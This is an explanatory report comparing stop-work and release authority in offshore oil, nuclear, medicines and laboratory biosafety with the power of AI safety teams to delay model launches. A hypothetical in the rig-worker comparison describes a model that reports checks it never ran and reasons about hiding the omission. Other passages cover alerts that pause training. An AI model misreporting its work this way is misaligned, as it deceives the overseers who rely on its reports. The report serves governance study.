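# Stop-work authority of safety staff in industry and laboratories, and the power of AI safety teams to delay releases

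## What stop-work authority is, and how an AI release is decided

Stop-work authority is the right, and often the duty, of a worker or safety officer to halt a task they judge dangerous, without punishment. Oil companies, refineries and chemical plants commonly grant it, and some grant it to everyone on site, including contractors. AI companies also employ safety staff, who test new models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, but these staff mostly advise. Executives or a board committee decide whether to release a model. Whether AI safety teams should have authority closer to a refinery worker's is an open question in AI governance. The question is confusing because people use "stop", "block" and "veto" for quite different powers.

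### Four terms and three powers

The United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), a guide from a large industrial union to its local branches, adds the condition that work stays stopped until someone has investigated the hazard and dealt with it "to the satisfaction of workers, the union and management". For example, a roofer uses stop-work authority by calling the whole crew down because the wind has risen.

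Release authority is the power to decide whether a finished product, such as a drug batch or an AI model, may go out. A pharmacist who must sign for each batch of a medicine before it leaves the factory has release authority. A veto is a refusal that the people running the project cannot override on their own. The pharmacist has a veto if the plant manager cannot ship the batch without the signature. Someone in an advisory role may assess and recommend, but someone else decides. For example, an engineer may advise a town council to close a bridge, but the council may keep it open.

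Arguments about who should be able to "stop" something tend to confuse three powers. Any worker may have the right to halt a task. Under US construction rules, for example, a crane operator with a safety concern can refuse to handle a load until a qualified person has established that it is safe. A safety officer may have the wider power to halt an operation, for example by closing a whole scaffold, including the parts nobody has complained about. A gatekeeper has the power to withhold a product, which need not stop any work. A factory can keep making a medicine while a doubtful batch sits in the warehouse.

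The distinction matters for AI because a proposal to give safety teams "stop-work authority" over launches would give them the gatekeeper's power. The experience of roofers and crane operators who halt their own tasks is only indirectly relevant to such a proposal. Halting a training run is closer to what the safety officer does with the scaffold.

### Where stop-work authority came from

Stop-work authority, which can halt work for everyone on a job, extends an older and narrower right to refuse, which takes only the refusing worker off the job. US law forbids employers to retaliate against workers who refuse imminently dangerous work, and the Supreme Court defined that right in a ruling of 26 February 1980, according to the trade magazine *Occupational Health & Safety* (2019). In Canada, the Government of Ontario's *The right to refuse work* explains that workers may refuse work that seems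 unsafe for them or another worker, and must then report the refusal to a supervisor or employer.

Unions won the broader power in some contracts, and many employers wrote it into their own policies. Safety experts interviewed by Safety+Health, another trade magazine, recommend that employers go beyond the legal minimum and let any worker shut down operations when a hazard appears. *SEMS II Rule Mandates Stop Work Authority*, in Occupational Health & Safety, reports that US regulators have required offshore oil and gas operators to do this since 4 June 2013. No general US law requires it in other workplaces. Practice may not always match the policies. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's largest trade association, maintains that all workers in the industry have stop-work authority, but the United Steelworkers point out that the institute has offered no evidence.

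The union ranks stop-work authority fairly low among safety measures. It prefers that employers remove a hazard or engineer it away, and treats the authority to stop work as a backup for when those measures fail. It also warns employers against using the policy to shift blame onto workers who did not stop a job that went wrong.

### The steps of an AI release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and treats incident response separately. In more detail, the steps of a release are training, internal use, pre-release testing, safeguards, a recommendation, a decision, the launch, and later changes or withdrawal. These steps can overlap. Testing begins during training, and staff may be using a model while testers are still examining it.

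A developer first trains a model on enormous amounts of text, then improves it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may already run code and use tools at this stage, so it can do damage long before a customer sees it. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Its reasons were a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might be exceptionally good at hacking.

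The post that announced the pause, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also describes a standing procedure. A highest-priority alert from automated monitoring pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they "are expected to pause the activity". This is the step in a release where safety staff come closest to having stop-work authority. The procedure has a definite trigger and a time limit, and the teams are expected to stop if they are in doubt. The post does not name anyone who may restart the activity afterwards, and it does not protect a person who pauses a costly run over a false alarm.

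OpenAI has since argued for a check before training continues, as well as a way to stop it midway. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI would like these documents to become "safety cases", the thorough, evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but describes this as an aspiration.

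Internal use comes next, and a safety team with power only over the launch cannot stop it. Employees use the model for their own projects, sometimes before outsiders have finished testing it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers about this in its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). One answer was that, before broad internal use, outside evaluators had completed their tests of cyber-offence, scheming and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances), but not all their other tests. Another was that the outside tests came afterwards. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, covers internally used models only "in some cases", where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

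Safety staff do much of their work in pre-release testing, which checks a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before launch. For abilities, the framework sorts models into tiers. A model reaches the top tier for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Testers start with automated evaluations that they can run at scale. A low score can help rule out a tier. Because a high score does not prove that the model has reached the tier, testers follow up with slower and more expensive methods, such as having experts try to make the model misbehave. When testers still could not rule out a tier, OpenAI has sometimes treated the model as if it had reached it.

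Behaviour is harder to measure with a score. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and in use, simulated deployments, and adversarial auditing, in which testers deliberately stress the model to see whether it still behaves as intended.

Test results then determine what safeguards the model needs. Companies call their published rules on this a frontier safety framework. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model whose abilities reach the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Typical safeguards are software that detects dangerous requests, human review of suspicious activity, and tighter security around the model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios'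 *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI ran further evaluations and by 1 September had concluded, in *Path to Astra*, that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

Someone must then judge whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group advises executives. The executives accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving the launch, running more evaluations or strengthening the protections.

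At launch, the company publishes a report on the model's risks and tests. Safety staff keep monitoring for misuse and investigating incidents. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It reassesses sooner if further training materially changes what the model can do or if a serious incident occurs. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also restrict it or take it down. If the company has let people download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall those copies.

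### Six questions for comparing two arrangements

Arrangements with the same name can differ in almost every detail. Most of the examples below come from rules, policies and contracts that the United Steelworkers collected.

1. Who may stop? In California's oil refineries any employee, including a contractor's, may recommend shutting down a unit. The qualified operator in charge of the unit may actually do it, and does not need management's permission.
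2. What triggers the halt? The US legal right to refuse covers imminent danger. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, a body that chemical and oil companies fund, advises employers to let people stop work over "any doubts about safety", which is a far lower bar.
3. What stops? It may be a single lift, a production unit or a whole site. The policy of Southern Company, a US energy company, covers both individual tasks and group operations.
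4. Who must obey? If only the person who calls the halt puts down their tools, the power amounts to a right to refuse.
5. Who may restart the work, or overrule the halt? Under one contract at Chevron Phillips Chemical, work resumes only when the affected staff have talked the matter through and reached consensus. At the Delaware City refinery an unresolved dispute goes up to the department manager and the local union president, who report their findings to the refinery manager.
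6. What protects the person who stopped it? The Delaware City agreement rules out any loss of pay, seniority or benefits, even if the danger turns out never to have existed.

### A rig worker and a model tester

Suppose a worker on an American offshore rig notices during a routine job that the pressure in the well is rising when it should be steady. The federal rules in *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, settle most of the six questions. Anyone aboard may stop the work, without fear of reprisal, over a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Everyone told to stop must do so at once. Work resumes when the person with ultimate work authority, the named individual who has the final say on safety aboard, decides that there is no danger or that it has passed.

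The rules leave the worker to judge whether an odd reading counts as imminent danger, and the worker may have a minute to decide. The United Steelworkers say the reasons workers stay quiet at such moments include fear of dismissal, worry about the cost of a delay, and the belief that the decision belongs to management.

Suppose a tester at an AI company that works roughly as OpenAI does is testing a model seven days before its planned launch. In 6 of 200 simulated office tasks, the model's output lists checks that it never carried out, and in two of those six its written reasoning includes text about hiding the omission. The tester can stop the test but has no power over the launch, and can only take the finding to colleagues who may recommend a delay. It is unclear whether the finding triggers anything, because deception falls under what OpenAI calls loss of control, and OpenAI describes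 most of its risk tiers in that area as exploratory.

If the executives agree to a delay, it applies only to the launch, and employees who already use the model may well keep using it. If the executives disagree, they can launch despite the objection, perhaps with a paragraph about the behaviour in the model's published report. The tester's protection from retaliation then depends on company policy and any applicable whistleblower law.

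The two cases differ partly because the dangers differ. Rising pressure threatens the person reading the gauge and everyone nearby, and an inspection can often show fairly soon whether the alarm was justified. The model poses no obvious danger to the tester. If it harms anyone, the victims will probably be customers or strangers, perhaps months later, and six bad runs in a simulation are weak evidence of how often that will happen or how severe the harm will be. The older right to refuse fits the first kind of danger much better, since in Ontario it concerns harm to the worker or to another worker. Under the offshore rules, damage to the sea or the coast is also a reason to stop work.

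The tester also has more time. Workers need to be able to stop first and argue afterwards because, as the United Steelworkers observe, these decisions typically come in emergencies that leave little or no room for careful thought. A tester with a week can consult colleagues and rerun the tests, so urgency is a weaker reason to let one person alone halt a launch than to let one person alone halt work on a well. It is a stronger reason for the training alerts, where OpenAI's teams have half an hour. Giving safety staff a veto over launches therefore has to be justified mainly on other grounds. For example, the executives who decide stand to gain from shipping on time, while outsiders bear much of the risk.

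## What the rules give workers and safety staff in energy and industry

US offshore rules and the rules for US Department of Energy sites let every worker halt a task, and Norwegian and Swedish law gives this power to a workers' representative. Rules on nuclear equipment and medicines let quality staff, who check other people's work, hold back a part or product even when nobody is in immediate danger. An AI team that tests models before release is much more like these quality staff than like a rig crew.

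### Offshore oil and gas

Rig workers get their power to stop a job from section 250.1930 of the offshore rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, which has read the same since 2013. The section gives all personnel the "responsibility and authority" to stop work, so a worker who sees an imminent danger has a duty to act as well as permission. Personnel includes contractors' workers as well as the operating company's staff. A worker may also decline a task. When someone stops a job, the person in charge of it must make sure it stops in an orderly way, since some jobs are dangerous to abandon halfway.

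The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore safety, wrote this rule after the Deepwater Horizon explosion and oil spill of 2010. It gave its reasons and answered 35 sets of comments on its draft in the Federal Register (2013), the US government's official journal.

Some commenters wanted stop-work authority to stay voluntary. They pointed out that workers in past offshore accidents had hesitated to use it because they feared reprisals. BSEE replied that a mandatory programme was necessary to promote safety and to make sure everyone knew their responsibility. This answers only part of the objection, because a worker can know about the authority and still be afraid to use it. The rule requires companies to grant the authority "without fear of reprisal", but it sets out no remedy, such as reinstatement or back pay, for a worker whom the company punishes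 anyway. BSEE can only sanction the company, by citing it, fining it or moving to disqualify it as an operator.

Other commenters argued that most offshore work carries some danger, so the authority should apply only when a risk was significant as well as imminent. BSEE declined to add "significant" because significance is hard to quantify. It left each company to decide which activities and risks its stop-work programme should address, so the threshold may vary slightly between rigs. BSEE also said that the authority covers only the specific task that creates the danger. The rule lets a deckhand who sees a frayed sling stop the lift, but not shut down the whole platform.

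Commenters also discussed who should restart the work. One proposed the immediate supervisor, who would know most about the task. BSEE insisted on the person with ultimate work authority, reasoning that this person is responsible for safety and operations across the whole facility. Under section 250.1931, the company chooses that person, and everyone aboard must know who it is at all times. The person must be on the facility, even if it is a normally unmanned platform that a crew is visiting for the day. When a drilling rig and a platform work together, one person must have authority over both.

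Offshore, a single decision-maker is easy to follow in an emergency, but the company picks the person who can end a halt, and that person has to keep the operation running as well as safe. Work can restart without the agreement of the worker who stopped it, whereas the Chevron Phillips contract requires consensus among the affected staff. The offshore rules require the person with ultimate work authority to put the decision to restart in writing, and a worker who still thinks the job is unsafe can report it anonymously to BSEE.

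Much of the rule concerns making people aware of the authority. New arrivals must be trained in it, crews must review it at every safety-focused meeting, and it must appear in every job safety analysis, the written list of steps and hazards that a crew signs before starting work. Companies must keep records of the training and reviews for two years. They do not have to count the stops or report them to BSEE, so it is much easier for an inspector to check that workers know about the authority than whether they use it. One commenter suggested an independent, anonymous survey of safety culture on each operator's facilities at least every three years. BSEE saw value in the idea but left it for future guidance or rules.

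The stop-work sections look fairly settled. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) updated the industry standards that the offshore rules cite but did not change these sections. BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) includes a further revision of the safety management rules. It describes changes to management standards, audits and cybersecurity but mentions none to stop-work authority.

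### US Department of Energy sites

The US Department of Energy owns nuclear weapons plants and national laboratories, most of them run by contractors. Part 851 of its rules, published in February 2006, protects these contractors' workers roughly as the Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects workers in private industry (Department of Energy, 2015). The rule covers falls, chemicals and machinery, but generally not radiation, for which the department has separate rules. It also excludes sites under the naval nuclear propulsion programme, according to Chan Robles' *Worker Safety and Health Program*, an older online copy of the rule.

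This rule sets a lower threshold for stopping work than the offshore rule. Workers may stop work when they discover that employees are exposed to "imminently dangerous conditions or other serious hazards", according to FindLaw's copy of the rule, *Management responsibilities and worker rights and responsibilities*. A worker could presumably halt a job over solvent fumes that will damage colleagues' lungs over several months, even if nobody is in immediate danger. The offshore rule would cover this only if the worker could describe the danger as imminent.

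Unlike the offshore rule, the department's rule requires workers to use the authority "in a justifiable and responsible manner" and to follow the procedures in their site's approved safety programme. Workers have these rights "without reprisal", but a manager who disliked a stop could argue that it was not justifiable and so was not protected.

Managers' matching duty is also narrower than the workers' right. Managers must set up procedures that let workers stop or decline work over a serious hazard when the workers believe there is no time for the normal reporting system, according to Chan Robles' *Specific Program Requirements*. The workers' right to stop work has no such time condition. A contractor that wrote its procedures to match only the managers' duty could end up with a stop-work policy that covers only emergencies.

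The section on workers' rights also does not specify who may restart the work. That depends on each site's programme, which the department approves, so it may differ between laboratories under the same rule.

### Workforce representatives in Norway and Sweden

Norway and Sweden give the power to halt other people's work to a safety representative, an employee who acts for colleagues on health and safety. In Norway the employees elect this person. In Sweden the local union usually appoints the representative, but the employees choose one themselves if no union has a collective agreement with the employer.

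Section 6-3 of Norway's Working Environment Act lets a safety representative halt work they consider an immediate danger to employees' life or health, if nothing else can avert the danger. They may halt only as much work as they think necessary, and must tell the employer without delay what they have stopped and why. The work stays stopped until the government's Labour Inspection Authority decides whether it may continue. On Norwegian oil platforms, the offshore safety regulator makes this decision.

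Sweden's Work Environment Act has a similar rule in chapter 6, section 7. A safety representative may halt work that poses an immediate and serious danger after failing to get the employer to fix it, and the Swedish Work Environment Authority reviews the halt. Representatives may also stop work that someone does alone whenever safety calls for it and the employer will not act, even if the danger is not immediate. For example, a representative might stop a night watchman's rounds in a building with no phone signal.

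Ordinary employees in both countries can also stop their own work when it is dangerous. Norwegian employees must interrupt work that they believe cannot continue without danger to life or health. Swedish employees may stop work that puts them in immediate and serious danger if they cannot reach the employer or a safety representative, and they do not have to pay for any resulting loss.

The main difference from the American rules is outside review. On a US rig the company's own appointee lifts the halt, but in Norway and Sweden a government inspector decides when the representative and the employer cannot agree. The representative has a veto, although it may last only a few hours if the inspector sides with the employer. This system works because inspectors can visit a scaffold or a machine and judge it fairly quickly. An outside agency would probably take much longer to settle a dispute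 over an AI model's behaviour.

Both acts also protect representatives who halt work under these sections from liability for the employer's losses. Without this protection, few employees would risk stopping a production line that earns more in an hour than they do in a year. The acts also bar employers from making a representative's pay or working conditions worse because of the role.

The representative can halt work without being a safety professional or being right about the engineering. This power rests on the idea that someone who answers to the people in danger should be able to pause the work until an independent expert arrives. AI safety teams are in almost the opposite position, because they have the expertise but answer to the company, and most of the people a bad release might harm have no say in who serves on them.

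### Quality staff in nuclear power

US nuclear rules give specialist staff a role in checking equipment long before it can endanger anyone. Appendix B to part 50 of the nuclear regulations dates from 1970 and applies to the parts of a plant that prevent a serious accident or limit its effects. CustomsMobile's *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants* contains the appendix's criteria as they stood in August 2026. They cover each part from design and purchase to operation and repair.

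The first criterion requires quality staff to have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions are carried out. They must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". The person responsible for quality at each location must also have direct access to the managers they need to do the job. For example, a weld inspector should not depend on the approval of a construction manager who is behind schedule.

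None of these provisions gives staff a general power to stop work. A quality manager can report a bad weld to a senior executive, but the criterion does not oblige the executive to agree. It also requires only "sufficient" freedom from schedule pressure, which is open to interpretation.

Other criteria come closer to a power to stop work. Criterion X covers hold points, stages beyond which work must not proceed without the consent of a designated representative. For example, builders may have to wait for an inspector to examine steel reinforcement before they pour concrete over it. Because the work already has to wait, the inspector does not need to suspect a fault and avoids much of the burden that falls on a rig worker, who has to interrupt a job that would otherwise continue. Appendix B requires companies to record the applicable hold points in their documents, but does not list them itself.

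Under Criterion XV, the company must keep a part that fails a check out of use until it has reviewed the part and accepted, rejected, repaired or reworked it under written procedures. The criterion does not specify who decides, and the company may accept the part as it is. An industry standard, NQA-1, gives quality staff a firmer role. According to the text in a document from EFCOG, a group of Energy Department contractors, quality staff must have the freedom to ensure that further processing, delivery, installation or use "is controlled" until someone has properly resolved the problem.

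In every case, the trigger is a failure to meet a requirement, so a pump with the wrong grade of bolt can be held in a warehouse for weeks even though it endangers nobody there. Appendix B has no clause on retaliation, but a separate nuclear rule, section 50.7, forbids employers from punishing workers who raise safety concerns.

In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, proposed a voluntary alternative to Appendix B called Appendix T. Under the commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, companies could use it for later copies of a plant already built and operated, provided that they kept the safety equipment the same. Quality checks would be proportionate to the risk each part poses. The commission's staff compared the two appendices and maintain that Appendix T supports all of Appendix B's quality attributes, according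 to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). The committee agreed that Appendix T would be adequate for such plants and suggested that the commission reconsider whether to limit it to them.

### Medicines

Drug manufacturing has the closest counterpart to a safety team with a veto over an AI release. Factories make tablets or vaccines in batches, and European and American law give particular people the power to withhold a batch from patients.

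In the European Union this power belongs to the Qualified Person. Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines for human use, requires every manufacturer to have at least one available at all times. The Qualified Person normally needs a degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or a related subject, and at least two years' practical experience of testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer. Under Article 51, this person must ensure that the company made and checked each batch in line with the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation, which is the regulator's approval to sell it. The Qualified Person then certifies the batch in a register, which the company must keep available to inspectors for at least five years.

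Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice divides batch release into three steps. Staff check how the factory made and tested the batch, the Qualified Person certifies it, and the company then moves it into saleable stock. Until the batch is certified, it stays at the manufacturing site or travels under quarantine. The Qualified Person may rely on colleagues' work and the company's quality system instead of repeating every test, but must make sure that this reliance is well founded.

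Suppose a factory has made 200,000 blood pressure tablets. The finished tablets pass every test, but the records show that a dryer ran six degrees too hot for twenty minutes. Annex 16 allows the Qualified Person to certify a batch after an unexpected deviation if the ingredients and the tablets still meet their registered specifications and the company has investigated thoroughly. If the investigation is not thorough, or the heat might have shortened the tablets' shelf life, the Qualified Person can refuse to sign. The company cannot lawfully sell the tablets without that signature.

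This is a real veto, but the law does little to make its holder independent. A licence holder with the right qualifications may act as their own Qualified Person, so the owner of a small firm can also be the person who approves its batches. A company with several Qualified Persons might also be tempted to look for one who will sign. The directive contains no specific protection against dismissal for refusing a batch. However, member states must ensure that Qualified Persons do their duty and may suspend one who faces proceedings for neglecting it, so someone who signs for a bad batch risks their career.

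US drug manufacturing rules give the same kind of power to a department. Section 211.22 requires a quality control unit with the "responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, containers, labels and finished drugs. The company designates the unit, which in a small firm may be one person. The unit must review a batch's production records before release, and the company must investigate any unexplained discrepancy. The company must reject a finished batch that fails its specifications, although it may sometimes reprocess the material and test it again. A drug made in breach of these rules is legally adulterated, and regulators can act against both the drug and the person responsible.

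The American unit also approves or rejects unfinished material during manufacture, for example at the end of a significant phase, as well as the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality. A European Qualified Person's formal power lies mainly in the certificate at the end of production, although Annex 16 makes that person responsible for ensuring that earlier stages met the rules. The American arrangement would be the better model for an AI safety team meant to approve stages of training as well as the launch.

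The comparison with an AI release works well in several respects. Both decisions concern a finished product, the people at risk are strangers who cannot inspect it themselves, and there is usually time to investigate.

A Qualified Person has a much easier question than an AI safety team would. By the time a batch reaches the Qualified Person, a regulator has already judged from clinical trials that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, and has approved the way the company makes and tests it. The Qualified Person only has to check whether the batch matches what the regulator approved. AI companies largely write their own standards in their frontier safety frameworks, and some of those standards are vague. A team that could veto any model it considered too dangerous would be doing part of the drug regulator's job as well as the Qualified Person's.

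A closer equivalent of the Qualified Person would be someone who must certify that a model has passed the tests, and has the safeguards, that the company's framework requires. This power would be narrower than a general veto and easier to defend, because executives could not accuse the certifier of imposing personal opinions about risk. The certifier would catch a launch that skipped a promised test, but would not help the tester who found six dishonest runs in 200 unless the company had already set a limit on such behaviour.

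Anyone who withheld a signature at an AI company would probably also face far more pressure than someone who did so at a drug company. A drug company expects to lose some batches and can generally replace one within weeks, while an AI company may have only one flagship model ready for launch.

### Which powers reach beyond imminent danger

The table leaves out individual rights to refuse one's own task, and compares only powers over other people's work or over a product.

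| Rules | Who has the power | What can trigger it | Who can lift the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US offshore | Everyone aboard | Imminent danger to people or the environment | The company's appointee with ultimate work authority |
| US Department of Energy sites | Every worker | Imminent danger or another serious hazard | Whoever the site's procedures name |
| Norway | Safety representative | Immediate danger to life or health | A government inspectorate |
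| Sweden | Safety representative | Immediate and serious danger, or a lesser one if someone works alone | A government inspectorate |
| US nuclear equipment | Quality staff and inspectors | A failed check, or a hold point that nobody has cleared | The designated inspector, or whoever the company's procedures name |
| EU medicines | Qualified Person | A batch that does not comply with the law or its authorisation | A Qualified Person |
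| US medicines | Quality control unit | A batch, ingredient or label that does not meet requirements | The quality control unit |

The powers that go to everyone mostly cover dangers that an ordinary worker can notice and that may cause harm before an expert can respond. Lawmakers seem to have accepted some false alarms in exchange for speed, and the offshore rule limits the resulting delays by letting one person restart the job quickly. The powers that go to specialists have a lower threshold for use. For example, a quality unit can reject a batch of a drug because its label is wrong, a problem that would not justify evacuating a rig. Department of Energy sites and Sweden's rule on lone work show that people who are not specialists can also be given powers with a lower threshold.

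The offshore and Energy Department rules expressly forbid reprisals, and the Norwegian and Swedish acts protect the representative's pay and conditions. The medicines rules, which give the strongest power over a product, have no comparable protection from punishment. They rely more on the legal consequences for a company that sells a batch without approval. A manager can pressure or replace a Qualified Person, but still needs the signature of one, who risks suspension for giving it improperly.

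An AI company could add a similar signature requirement to its own policy at any time. But unless the law also required the signature, the executives who created the rule could waive it when a launch was running late.

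## What the rules give safety officers in laboratories

A laboratory safety officer's power to halt work depends on the hazard and on the employer. US rules require hospitals to give their radiation safety officer authority to stop unsafe operations. Biosafety officers, who oversee work with viruses, bacteria and toxins, mostly inspect and advise, while a committee decides whether the work may go ahead. AI safety teams today are more like biosafety officers than radiation safety officers.

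### Radiation safety officers

A US hospital that treats patients with radioactive material needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or from a state that has an agreement with it. The federal rules for these licences, *Medical Use of Byproduct Material* (eCFR, 2002), require the hospital's management to appoint a radiation safety officer, who must accept the responsibility in writing. Under section 35.24, the hospital must give the officer enough authority, time and resources to identify radiation safety problems, start or recommend corrections, "stop unsafe operations", and verify that the corrections are made.

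Appendix B, the rule for quality staff at nuclear plants, lists very similar powers but leaves out the power to stop work. The medical rule also does not require the danger to be imminent. For example, if an officer found that a store of radioactive iodine had too little shielding, so that staff in the next room received a small extra dose every day, the officer could close the store even though the dose might take months to matter.

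The rule does not specify how long a halt lasts, who may end it, or whether a doctor can appeal. The officer's duty to verify corrections suggests that work should stay stopped until the officer is satisfied. A chief executive might still order a restart, but the hospital would then have trouble showing that it had given the officer "sufficient authority", as its licence requires. The hospital must also put the officer's authority in writing and keep the record, which an inspector can check.

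Radiation safety officers are harder to replace than most safety staff. A hospital must obtain an amendment to its licence before it changes its officer. It may use a qualified temporary officer for up to 60 days a year, but must notify the commission. A hospital that wanted to remove an officer for stopping a profitable treatment would therefore have to involve the commission. The officer can also veto some changes to the safety rules. A hospital may revise parts of its radiation protection programme without the commission's approval, but only if both the officer and management agree.

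Radiation safety officers have a similar power in industrial radiography, which uses radioactive sources to photograph the inside of welds and castings. According to FindLaw's *Radiation Safety Officer for industrial radiography*, their duties include taking control of corrective actions, "including stopping of operations when necessary". The medical rule instead requires the employer to provide the authority to stop work.

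The medical rule covers only radioactive material and radiation given to patients or research volunteers. Other parts of the regulations cover a biochemist who uses radioactive phosphorus to track molecules in a test tube.

### Biosafety officers

The main national rules on laboratory biosafety are the current guidelines of the National Institutes of Health, NIH (2024), which cover genetic engineering at institutions that the agency funds. An institution must appoint a biosafety officer only if it works at either of the two highest of four containment levels, grows cultures of more than ten litres, or studies gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a population unusually fast. Many universities could therefore do routine genetic research without a biosafety officer.

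In August 2026 NIH published a draft policy to replace these guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) lists the officer's duties as inspecting laboratories, reporting serious problems and violations, investigating incidents, and advising researchers and the biosafety committee. It does not mention stopping work. NIH's table of the most significant proposed changes (2026) includes none to the officer's duties, so the draft probably keeps the officer's existing role.

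The list of duties is not exhaustive, and the current guidelines allow an institution to adopt "any additional precautionary steps" it considers appropriate. A university can therefore let its biosafety officer halt experiments, but NIH does not require this.

In March 2026 the association of biosafety professionals, ABSA International (2026), had urged NIH to define the officer's role and to establish "clear authority" for biosafety oversight, comparable to that of the committees that oversee research on people and animals. The draft describes in some detail what the officer should do, but gives the officer no specific power over a researcher who ignores the officer's advice.

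The rules may treat radiation and biosafety officers differently partly because the officers work with different evidence. A radiation officer can compare a meter reading with a legal limit, and a sceptical doctor can repeat the reading. A biosafety officer more often has to judge technique, such as whether a researcher who opens tubes outside a safety cabinet is likely to infect someone. The legal basis also differs, since the radiation rules are conditions of a licence and NIH's are conditions of funding. AI testers face a similar difficulty to biosafety officers, because they rarely have an agreed limit to compare a worrying result with.

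### What the biosafety committee can withhold

The institutional biosafety committee approves an institution's work with certain biological materials. The current guidelines require at least five members, at least two of whom must have no other connection with the institution. These two represent the surrounding community, where people could be infected if a virus escaped.

The committee's main power is to withhold approval. Many experiments, including most that use disease-causing microbes to carry engineered genes, cannot begin until it approves them. A few of the riskiest also need NIH's approval. Researchers can start some of the safest experiments before the committee reviews them, but must file a registration when the work begins.

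This works like a hold point in nuclear construction. A Qualified Person has similar power over a batch of medicine, but only after the factory has made it. For AI, the committee would be a better model for approving a training run before it begins than for approving a launch.

Approval under the draft policy would last at most three years. Researchers would need the committee's approval before making any change that might affect safety, and committee members could not vote on their own projects.

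The draft does not expressly give the committee power to suspend an approved project. Under the draft, the committee reviews approved research periodically and decides after an incident whether the laboratory needs more precautions. But the draft counts failure to "maintain" the committee's approval as a violation that the institution must report to NIH immediately. If a university's own policy lets the committee withdraw approval, a researcher who continued without it would get the whole university in trouble with NIH.

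The draft would considerably widen the range of work that needs approval to include naturally occurring pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause brain disease) as well as engineered organisms. For example, a team growing unmodified tuberculosis bacteria would need the committee's approval under NIH's rules. But the draft would also let a single member or a small group approve some lower-risk research on the committee's behalf, which the current guidelines do not permit.

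The draft would also let NIH stop work across a whole institution. An institution could not do covered research until NIH had approved its written assurance that it would follow the policy, and NIH could restrict or withdraw that approval. NIH accepted comments on the draft until 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH published the final version.

The government has paused work identified in 2025 as potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, which could make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* says the work remains paused until the agency sets out detailed requirements. A university committee could not restart such a project on its own, even if it considered the project safe.

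### The responsible official for dangerous pathogens

Separate federal rules cover "select agents", the pathogens and toxins, such as botulinum toxin, that the government considers a serious threat to public, animal or plant health. Every organisation registered to hold them must have a responsible official, whom the government approves after a security check. According to FindLaw's copy of section 73.9, this person must be on site, ensure that each registered space is inspected annually, and have "authority and responsibility to act on behalf of the entity". The definition in eCFR also gives the official "authority and control to ensure compliance" with the rules.

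These provisions do not mention stopping work, but someone who must ensure compliance and can act for the organisation could presumably halt a rule-breaking experiment without waiting for a committee. NIH does not require a biosafety officer to have that much authority.

It is less clear what the official could do about an experiment that followed every rule but still looked dangerous. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* advises that the official needs enough standing for staff to recognise their authority, and the ability to provide "direct input" to change operations, personnel and facilities. Giving input is weaker than making the decision, so an official whose director disagreed about a lawful experiment might have to rely on persuasion, or on the director's reluctance to quarrel with someone the government had approved.

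### Four university policies

NIH's rules leave a lot to universities, whose policies vary. The four compared here are Ohio State University's *Biohazard Violation*, UMass Dartmouth's *Roles & Responsibilities*, Colorado State University's *Biosafety* (1978, last revised in 2020), and the University at Buffalo's *Biosafety Manual*. The principal investigator is the scientist who leads a laboratory group and is responsible for its work.

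| University | Biosafety officer's role | Who may halt work | Principal investigator's appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio State | Investigates with others and issues stop-work orders | The officer, in cooperation with the research compliance office and committee chairs | To the relevant committees, then the Vice President for Research |
| UMass Dartmouth | Advises, inspects and reports | The committee, its chair or a senior university official | None stated |
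| Colorado State | Advises, inspects, investigates and votes on the committee | The committee, temporarily | None stated |
| Buffalo | Gives technical and regulatory advice | Not stated | None stated |

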